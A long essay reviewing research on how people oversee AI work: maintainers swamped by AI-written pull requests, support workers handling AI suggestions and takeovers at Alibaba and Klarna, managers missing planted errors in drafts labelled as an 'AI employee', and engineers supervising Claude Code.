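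Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes an account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. If a careful review takes half an hour, a maintainer would need six hours to review them all.

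Writing a pull request used to take a lot of effort, so Lamb could treat it as a sign that the author cared about the project and deserved a considered reply. Now a short prompt to an AI agent can produce a pull request. Lamb finds that much of the resulting code is "correct" in a narrow sense but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. A test suite can't catch that, so a reviewer has to know what the software is for.

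Discussing the code with its author has become less useful too. Lamb (2026) reports in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. He borrows the term "meat proxy" for a contributor who only relays messages between the maintainer and an AI. This relaying is interface work, and it wastes the maintainer's time because Lamb could give the same comments to an AI directly.

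Other maintainers report better experiences with AI contributions. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library. He found that early AI fixes patched symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year they have mostly been in the right area. Users who once sent only bug reports can now include a fix. De Icaza also complains about people who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back its output, which he says does damage even when it happens only occasionally.

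The difference may partly reflect the size of the projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI contributions affected large projects most, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. A well-known project attracts more people who want credit for contributing to it, whereas SwiftTerm's contributions probably come mostly from its users.

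*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) points out that delayed decisions add to the strain on maintainers and leave contributors waiting for a review. In a long queue, contributors who wrote their code with care presumably wait as long as those who didn't.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Yet *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Some of these pull requests probably belong to people working alone on small projects, and developers who check the code while chatting with the agent leave no record on GitHub. Neither figure measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

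Rejection is also a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites another study that attributes only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests to a clear failure by the agent. That fits Lamb's complaint about working code that nobody needs. The same paper reports Rahman and Shihab's (2026) finding that people change agents' code less often than human-written code after it is merged, but that the changes are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. Evidently, reviewers miss some errors, or nobody reviews the code that contains them.

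Maintainers can use AI to review code as well as write it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares maintainers who had started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who had not yet started. Those with the tool reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, each with about 14 percent more comments, so they had roughly a quarter more comments to deal with. The tool has not so far reduced maintainers' workload, though the extra work may be worthwhile if the tool finds real problems.

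Projects have instead begun to limit incoming pull requests. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, or turn pull requests off. DataFusion has introduced a cap. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), projects' policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and answer for the result. A cap protects reviewers' time whoever wrote the code, but an accountability rule is harder to enforce because contributors can claim to stand behind code they never read.

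Lamb used to give priority to newcomers' work because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community. He now plans to favor people who use the software, and argues that newcomers can learn more from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. That may well be true of learning to program, but much of the knowledge needed to judge what belongs in DataFusion comes from having an experienced maintainer reject one's code and explain why.

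## Customer support: people who speak for an AI and people who take over from it

Customer support workers spend much of their day passing information between a company and its customers, which language models can also do. At some companies, an AI suggests replies and a worker decides what to send. The worker sees every case but may end up just relaying what the AI writes. At other companies, the AI talks to the customer and a worker takes over when it can't resolve the problem. These workers see mostly difficult cases, sometimes after the customer has already lost patience.

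### Suggested replies at a software company

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 business software company and its subcontractors. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats of about 40 minutes. The company introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant's makers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

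The rollout took place mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Two trainers ran all the sessions and the budget was limited, so people on the same team often started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these staggered starts to fit

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β*AIᵢₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is the output of worker *i* in month *t*, and AI is 1 once that worker has the assistant. *α* removes permanent differences between workers, *δ* removes events that affect everyone, such as tax season, and *X* accounts for time in the job. *β* is the effect of the assistant. Managers chose when each worker got the assistant, so they could have favored people who were about to improve anyway. But the productivity gain did not shrink when Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on the dates a worker's company, office and team first got access.

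Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2.0. They finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customer satisfaction scores barely changed. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and saw slight falls in both the share of problems they resolved and their satisfaction scores. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

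Customers' messages also became friendlier, by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a standard deviation. Before workers had the assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6 percent of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter. In Garicano's model of a hierarchy, fewer such requests would let each manager support more workers. But a confident reply can reassure a customer without being a better one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many chats actually reached a manager. Requests seem to have fallen most among less skilled and newer workers, who also resolved more of their customers' problems, so better answers probably explain part of the drop.

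### Judging suggestions or passing them on

Workers followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average, counting those they copied and those they retyped almost word for word. This rate doesn't show whether they rejected the bad suggestions.

The fifth of workers who followed suggestions most closely in their first month became almost 25 percent more productive, compared with 10 percent for the fifth who followed them least. Workers who were skeptical at first came to follow more suggestions, perhaps because they saw that the suggestions helped. But the best workers increased their use just as quickly, even though their chats had become slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have relied on the assistant too much, since accepting an adequate suggestion takes less effort than writing a good reply.

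Software outages tested whether workers had learned from the assistant or were only passing on its suggestions. During outages, their chats were still 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the assistant, and the gain grew with months of exposure. Only workers who had followed suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, so passing on good replies may have taught them something. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and they cover only the length of chats, not whether workers solved the problem. They also show how well people work without the assistant, not how well they catch its mistakes.

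An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba comes closer to testing that. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers used it in 21.5 percent of chats, and sent its text unedited about three times as often as they edited it.

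Ni and colleagues compared the type of problem the assistant had inferred with the type the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Workers with the lowest earlier ratings used the suggestion 40.4 percent of the time when the two matched and 37.0 percent when they didn't. The highest-rated workers used it 19.7 and 15.5 percent of the time. Neither group was much less likely to use a suggestion when the assistant had apparently misread the problem. The measure is imperfect, partly because a worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis may also have recorded it as the right one.

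As at the software company, the best workers did worse with AI. The top fifth's ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these workers spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, which may explain the decline. The bottom fifth's ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points, but this is almost exactly the raw change in their ratings after they got the assistant. Workers selected because they had a bad month usually rebound without help, and a good comparison group should have removed that rebound, making the estimate smaller than the raw change. Some of the convergence between strong and weak workers may therefore be chance.

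Newer tools can also carry out a worker's instructions. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt. The adviser still decides what to do, while the AI does the coordination work of moving information between systems. The 64 percent figure measures speed, not how often advisers catch a wrong code.

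### Klarna from 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, let an AI talk to its customers directly. In February 2024, it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. According to Direct Selling News, customers could still ask for a person.

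Klarna also estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, which doesn't mean that the company had dismissed 700 people. At 160 hours a month, 700 people would have just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Either Klarna's human workers handle several chats at once, or the AI received mostly questions that a person could also have answered quickly. If the questions were mostly easy, that partly explains the drop from 11 minutes to 2.

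Contrary Research reports that in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the company had gone "too far" in automating customer service and said it would hire people again. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to keep using AI for easy questions and offer human support as a VIP service. Klarna would recruit some of these support workers from its own customers, who could log in when it needed them.

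Meanwhile, the AI's share of the work kept growing. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna could both hire people and expand its AI because its business was growing. Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million customers and 27 percent more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 Klarna gave a small group of users a separate assistant for shopping, bookings and returns.

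The figures on the AI's performance come from Klarna itself and mostly cover volume, speed and savings. They don't show how often a person who took over a chat found that the AI had been wrong.

### Call center jobs in the United States and the Philippines

Call center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while major American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. ChatGPT came out six years into that period, so these figures don't show how much of the growth happened after companies had capable chatbots.

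AI may be moving some jobs between countries as well as eliminating others. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. The AI assistant they studied made workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. An American company could then close a call center in Ohio and hire a smaller number of new workers in Manila, which would raise employment in the Philippines but lower it worldwide.

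A company can need fewer workers even if its AI never talks to customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. Whether jobs disappear depends partly on whether customers ask for more help once it becomes faster and better.

### Taking over from an AI at Alibaba

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI that talked directly to Taobao's customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 support workers, 302 of whom Alibaba randomly assigned to supervise the AI. The AI handled standard requests, about 6 percent of all chats, and the workers handled the rest. One algorithm checked for frustrated customers and another for requests the AI couldn't handle. Either could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

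Standard chats became about 15 percent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose by about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

To see when takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues matched each chat that the AI had started with a similar one that a person had handled throughout. The table shows the differences. The changes in length come from converting the study's logarithmic estimates, which the paper reads directly as percentages. (It gives 64.6 percent where the correct figure is 48.)

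| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When a request was beyond the AI, the takeover took extra time but left customers as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start. Takeovers prompted by a customer's frustration went much worse. The alarm usually came late in the chat, and workers then sent fewer messages, asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, though they showed as much empathy as in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into cases they think they can't save. The pay scheme may have added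 to the problem, since it apparently offered a quality bonus only for chats where the request was beyond the AI.

The matching probably exaggerates how badly these takeovers went. Wang and colleagues matched chats on the topic, the tone of the first message, and the customer's and worker's history. But a chat counted as "frustrated" only if it later went wrong, while its match could have gone well or badly. Some of these customers would have become angry with a person too. For chats that the AI finished alone, the matching probably makes the results look better than they were, because none of these chats had set off an alarm. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person.

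The cases that reached people also differed from those the AI completed. Payment questions made up 73 percent of the chats the AI finished alone and 41 percent of those the algorithm flagged as beyond it. For after-sales problems, such as returns, the shares were 3 and 20 percent. A company could assign the flagged cases to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists could lose touch with ordinary problems and burn out from dealing with angry customers all day. In the experiment, workers also kept their own chats, and their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because they could give each one more attention.

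Workers stepped in before the algorithms in about a fifth of the chats people took over. That shows some independent judgment, but it doesn't show how often workers caught the AI's errors, because nobody counted its mistakes in the chats it finished alone. Repeat contacts are a crude measure of mistakes on Taobao, where customers came back within a week after 43 percent of all chats.

### What the worker receives and can change

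Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat with a customer who had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The customer, who had not opened the package, asked where the money was. A worker took over, asked for the order number, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and refunded the rest.

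The worker needed more than the AI's account of the case to do this. A summary that read "refund processed successfully" would have been true but hidden the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general design guide, recommends handing over the original request word for word, along with what the AI has tried, why it stopped and a clearly labeled suggestion. Commercial systems already pass on much of this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation and relevant data, and that Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full email thread. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. But the paper finds no evidence in these examples that the person receiving the case understands it.

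The worker also had the authority to return the fee. On Taobao, standard procedures set out what support workers may offer, and the suggestion tool that Ni and colleagues studied did not change them. Access to the tool made workers about 8 percent faster at identifying problems and raised ratings by 0.04 points, but customers returned with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues attribute this last result partly to the procedures. Customers whose claims fall outside the rules still don't get a refund, though a better explanation may please them.

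A worker who can only explain such a refusal is doing interface work, which may still be worth paying for. Customers rated the AI lower even when they came back no more often than after talking to a person, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the AI communicated. Klarna evidently thinks some customers value human contact enough to justify including it in a VIP service. But a customer who asks for a person because the AI wrongly refused a refund wants somebody who can reverse the decision. A worker who can neither reverse it nor escalate the case makes the conversation more pleasant but doesn't get the customer a refund.

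## HR and finance managers who sign off AI drafts

Alibaba's refund procedures limit what a support worker can offer, but a manager who reviews a draft budget can usually change any line in it. That authority is more useful the more carefully the manager reads. Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, tested whether managers read less carefully when they think of the AI that wrote a draft as an employee.

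They first surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, most of them in the United States. Of these, 31 percent said their leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent said their organization lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The practice is more common in large firms. The managers came from a network of paid experts, and more than a third worked in technology or financial services, so these shares could well be lower among all firms.

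### The same drafts under three labels

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. HR managers reviewed five job descriptions and finance managers reviewed five budget documents, with 20 minutes for the whole set. The researchers had planted errors in all of them. Every manager in a given field saw the same drafts, but chance decided what each one read about where the drafts came from:

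- The first group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using.
- The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart.
- The third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

The first two descriptions differ in time on the team as well as in label. The tool was new, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might seem a reason to trust it. Alex had also been there for six months, so the third group helps to show whether managers check any established subordinate's work less carefully, or only an AI subordinate's.

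Wiles and colleagues scored each review in two ways. Recall is the share of planted errors that the manager caught, which is the error detection rate. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the two:

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47, which is close to the average in the experiment.

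### Average results and the firms with AI on their charts

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers told the drafts came from a tool caught 41 percent of the errors, and those told they were ALEX-3's work caught almost exactly as many. Given the reported standard error, the true difference could be as large as about four percentage points in either direction. Some managers hadn't absorbed the label, which would weaken any measured effect. Only 76 percent of the tool group could say afterwards who had supposedly written the drafts, compared with 89 percent of the ALEX-3 group.

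Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter more in firms that already list AI agents on their charts, because managers elsewhere may take "AI employee" as a mere figure of speech. To test this, they fitted

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃*C* + *β*₄(*A* × *C*) + controls

where *A* is 1 for managers who read about ALEX-3, *H* is 1 for those who read about Alex, and *C* is 1 if the manager's organization has AI agents on its charts. The effect of the AI employee label is *β*₁ in ordinary firms and *β*₁ + *β*₄ in firms with agents on their charts. For the share of errors caught, *β*₁ is 0.015 and *β*₄ is −0.086, which gives a fall of 7.1 percentage points in the second kind of firm. The table shows the results for those firms.

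| Outcome | AI tool | Change if AI employee | Change if human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7 points | +5 points |
| Flags that marked real errors | 70% | −8 points | +2 points |
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | −6 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | – |

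F1 fell by 16 percent of its starting value, which is the "16%" in the paper's abstract. The error detection rate fell from 37 to 30 percent, a relative drop of about 19 percent. Requests for further review rose by 44 percent. The managers who read about ALEX-3 also flagged more passages that were fine, so they weren't just being more selective.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Wiles and colleagues asked about the charts before they assigned the labels, so the comparison between labels within these firms is still randomized. But if 23 percent of the 813 managers belonged to such firms, only about 62 were assigned to each label, and fewer still submitted reviews that could count toward the error figures. Based on the reported standard errors, the true fall in errors caught could be from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

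The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), is dated three days before the experiment began. It lists error detection and escalation among the outcomes and gives a planned sample of about 260 managers per label. It doesn't mention a split by organizational chart or list perceived accountability as an outcome. Either could be in the full analysis plan, which is not public. In a November 2026 summary of the newest version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, Ragnar Heil notes that the split was not the primary one they had registered.

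Wiles and colleagues also split the sample by daily AI use, by industry and by firm size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. They take this as evidence that the charts matter, and not just enthusiasm for AI or company size. But testing four splits gives four chances of a lucky result. A crude correction is to multiply each *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) by four. This gives about 0.02 for escalation and 0.12 for F1, so only the escalation result remains statistically significant.

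Wiles and colleagues also ran their equation with the human employee as the reference group, which leaves *β*₄ unchanged. Their finding that the AI employee label again had a different effect in firms with agents on their charts therefore repeats the first result. The last two columns of the table give better evidence that managers treat ALEX-3 differently from Alex. Checking and escalation move in opposite directions there, though the estimates for Alex are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

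Firms were also not randomly assigned to put AI on their org charts. Those that do are larger, and their managers are more junior and more often have bosses who encourage them to use AI. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that the label matters to managers in such firms, and the evidence is stronger for escalation than for missed errors. It can't show that adding an agent to a firm's org chart would make its managers careless.

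Public accounts vary in how much of this they report. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* article, and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, both report that the source of the documents generally made little difference before turning to the subgroup. But BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* says that managers in a study of more than 1,200 identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was an "employee", and BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither mentions that the figure applies only to a subgroup of probably fewer than 200 people.

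BCG does not explain the 18 percent. The July 2026 version of the paper still has 16 percent, according to Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, and the newest version has 17. All three figures are within the range from the 16 percent fall in F1 to the 19 percent fall in errors caught, so small changes in the sample or the measure could explain the differences. Omitting the subgroup is the more serious problem, because a reader would conclude that the label affects managers everywhere.

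Press coverage has also confused the survey with the experiment. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that managers in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, which is marked preliminary, the AI employee label had no significant effect on worries about job security. In the survey, those worries and lower trust were more common among managers whose leaders call AI a teammate, but this is a correlation. The label also didn't make managers keener to adopt AI, which is one reason firms give for using the label. But about 90 percent of the managers were already keen, so there was little room for an increase.

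### Blaming the system and blaming the nearest person

Wiles and colleagues explain their results through accountability. People tend to put more effort into decisions they expect others to judge. A manager who writes a budget with a tool is clearly its author, so they have a reason to read it before signing. But if ALEX-3 wrote the budget, the mistakes seem to be ALEX-3's. Wiles told Dunham that someone who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might come to think Steve had made its mistakes. Krass describes a firm with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it.

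Kevin can't lose a bonus or a job, and no court can hold him liable. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between perceived and enforceable responsibility an "accountability wedge". They also expect real authority to shift to the AI.

Wiles told *The New York Times* that managers check human subordinates closely because they feel a subordinate's mistake is their own. The data support only part of this explanation. In firms with agents on their charts, managers assigned themselves about 51 percent of the accountability for a tool's drafts, 45 percent for Alex's and 42 percent for ALEX-3's. They felt only slightly more responsible for Alex's work than for ALEX-3's, yet checked it much better. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about six points of accountability from the manager to the AI, but F1 did not fall, so feeling less responsible may not be enough to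 make people careless. Managers might also check Alex's drafts because they know what a new hire tends to get wrong, or because a person can learn from corrections. They were more willing to coach Alex than the tool, but no more willing to coach ALEX-3 than the tool.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different mismatch between blame and control, based on several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to the controls of a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame, but this protects the technology at that person's expense, according to EPIC, an organization of ethnographers. The Detroit officers whose police chief blamed them for a false face-recognition match were in this position.

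In Elish's cases, other people blame somebody who had little control. In the experiment, people had control, since they could flag anything they liked, but they assigned part of the blame to software. Both can happen in the same company. A manager may skim a budget because ALEX-3 is supposed to be responsible for it. If the budget is wrong, the company can't discipline ALEX-3, so it holds the manager who signed responsible. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the manager could have found the error with the time and information available.

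SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly use AI in decisions. When the AI only assists, the worker, such as a clinician, still makes the decision and is responsible for it. When it schedules or allocates work, its output becomes the default, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. When it acts as what the researchers call an arbiter, it approves or refuses a loan, for example, by itself, and the worker has to explain the result to the customer.

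Explaining the arbiter's decisions is interface work. The workers wanted reasons they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they could neither change nor fully understand. The researchers held sixteen interviews, too few to establish how common this is, and spoke only to workers, not to the managers who had bought the systems. But SmarterArticles also cites a multi-year field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found workers justifying AI decisions they had not made.

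### Whether a second review makes up for a weaker first one

The managers who caught fewer of ALEX-3's errors asked for another review more often. Wiles and colleagues see this as passing the work on, and in the newest version of their paper they compare it to hot potato. They write that such a request "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". Wiles told Dunham that the managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel that checking it is no longer their job. Matthew Kropp, a coauthor at BCG, told Rogelberg that the practice makes more work for someone else.

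But asking for help can also be good judgment. When a further review cost nothing, 97 percent of the tool group asked for one. Wiles and colleagues then offered a bet. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more, while those who didn't ask kept what they had. If *p* is the chance that a manager caught fewer than half, asking pays on average when

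3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0

that is, when *p* is above one half. On these terms, only 46 percent asked. The 22-point rise comes from this second version, so it may partly reflect managers who knew that they had checked badly.

By this standard, the managers who read about ALEX-3 decided better. In firms with agents on their charts, about 68 percent of the ALEX-3 group made the choice that their own performance justified, compared with about 51 percent of the tool group. But if most managers caught fewer than half the errors, as the averages suggest, asking was usually the right choice, and a group could have been right more often just by asking more often. The label also didn't significantly lower managers' stated confidence in signing off, which fits with some of them passing the work on without having more doubts about it.

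What matters to the company is how many errors remain at the end. The experiment had no second reviewer, so Wiles and colleagues couldn't measure that, but a rough calculation is possible. Let *r* be the share of errors that the first reviewer catches, *e* the chance that they ask for another review, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer catches. The total caught is then

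*r* + *e*(1 − *r*)*s*

The estimates for firms with agents on their charts give *r* = 0.37 and *e* = 0.50 for a tool's drafts, and *r* = 0.30 and *e* = 0.72 for ALEX-3's drafts.

| Second reviewer catches | Total caught, AI tool | Total caught, AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the remaining errors | 43% | 40% |
| 37% | 49% | 49% |
| 60% | 56% | 60% |

The two labels leave the same number of errors if the second reviewer is about as good as a manager checking a tool's work, so the company pays for 22 more reviews per hundred and catches no more errors. With a better second reviewer, the AI employee label leads to fewer errors. The calculation assumes that managers ask for help equally often whether they did well or badly. It also assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to find than the rest, which is optimistic because the first reviewer will have caught the obvious ones. The second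 reviewer may also be less careful after hearing that a manager has already checked the document. Escalation can therefore make up for a weak first check, but only if the second reviewer reads the document properly.

### Named owners and other remedies

The experiment comes close to testing only one remedy, a penalty for unnecessary escalation. Requests for further review fell from 97 to 46 percent when managers could lose tickets for an unnecessary request. But the same managers answered both versions of the question, and the second also rewarded them for asking when they had done badly, so the effect of a penalty alone is unknown. Managers were still not good at choosing when to ask. Overall, 58 percent of the tool group chose in line with their performance, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

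Everything else in the paper is advice. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who answers for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and making sure that escalation doesn't replace careful checking. These are sensible extensions of older research on accountability, but no group in the experiment had a named owner or a review standard. Researchers have found that a named safety lead helps in teams of AI agents, but a manager reviewing a budget is in a different situation. The experiment used planted errors only to measure the reviews, so it doesn't show whether managers become more careful when they know their company plants errors in their ordinary work.

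Advice on the "employee" label conflicts. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues warn that treating AI as an employee can weaken reviews and accountability. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation. Fuller also wants people to stay responsible for oversight, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. A firm could give an agent a defined role and regular evaluations and still call it a tool. The experiment can't show whether that would work, because the ALEX-3 description combined the word "employee" with a name, a place on the organization chart and a reporting line.

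Named owners may be hard to find. BSI, the British standards body, reported in July 2026 that there was limited evidence of organizations consistently having clear owners of AI. Naming an owner can also bring back Elish's problem. SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent of a panel of 29 AI experts, assembled by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision-makers. The article presenting the panel's views recommends naming an accountable person for every decision and also sharing responsibility with the developers who built the system and the company that deployed it. SmarterArticles objects that a company can name someone much more easily than it can share out responsibility, so a court or a newspaper will find the name first.

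It is fair to hold managers responsible for errors in AI drafts only if they are able to check the drafts. The managers in the experiment averaged four minutes per document, and even under the tool label, those in firms with agents on their charts missed 63 percent of the errors. Undoing the label's effect would catch about seven more of every hundred errors. If a company made these managers answer for the other 63 without giving them more time, better records to check the drafts against or a competent second reader, it would have someone to blame but would probably not catch many more errors.

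## Software engineers who supervise coding agents

Software engineers are better placed to oversee an AI's work than a manager reviewing its draft budget, who may have little to check it against. Engineers can run the AI's code, test it automatically and go back to an earlier version if something breaks. They were also early to hand whole tasks to AI agents, so there is a good deal of evidence on how they supervise these agents. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code.

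### Delegation and mentoring at Anthropic

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from that month and the previous February. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and thought it made them 50 percent more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. Some may have counted work that needs a light check as fully delegated, while others may have counted only work that needs no check.

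The engineers mostly delegated tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to verify, and kept design decisions for themselves. Between February and August, however, the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent. In the average transcript, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

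Deming's model implies that people delegate tasks whose results they are poorly placed to judge. Some of the engineers did this. One, who normally worked on servers, used Claude to build a complex user interface that impressed the company's designers, and had to explain that Claude had done the work. Others used Claude only where they could follow everything it did. A security engineer described one proposal from Claude, whose flaws took experience to see, as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior.

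Employees also began taking their questions to Claude first. One sent it 80 to 90 percent of their questions, and another depended on their team 80 percent less but called the remaining 20 percent crucial. This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, with AI answering the routine questions so that experts deal only with the exceptions. About half of the interviewees said their teams worked together much as before. Some expected to spend more time reaching agreement with colleagues while AI did the programming, which would leave people with more of the coordination work.

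Several people said that Claude now coaches junior staff in place of senior engineers. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came with fewer questions, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. Senior engineers may also lose a way to find out what juniors have misunderstood, because they don't see the questions that juniors take to Claude.

The respondents work for the company that sells Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to respond. The productivity estimates deserve particular caution because the research nonprofit METR has found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. The complaints about lost skills and lost contact are more believable, since they don't make the employer's product look good. The transcripts don't depend on memory,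 but they record how long Claude worked alone and don't show how carefully anyone checked the result.

### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for a problem that several engineers raised. Using Claude safely requires checking its code, but people learn to check code largely by writing and debugging it themselves. One engineer said that Claude goes straight to the problem, whereas engineers who solve a hard problem by hand read a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant but still helps them understand how the whole system works. Another worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to program.

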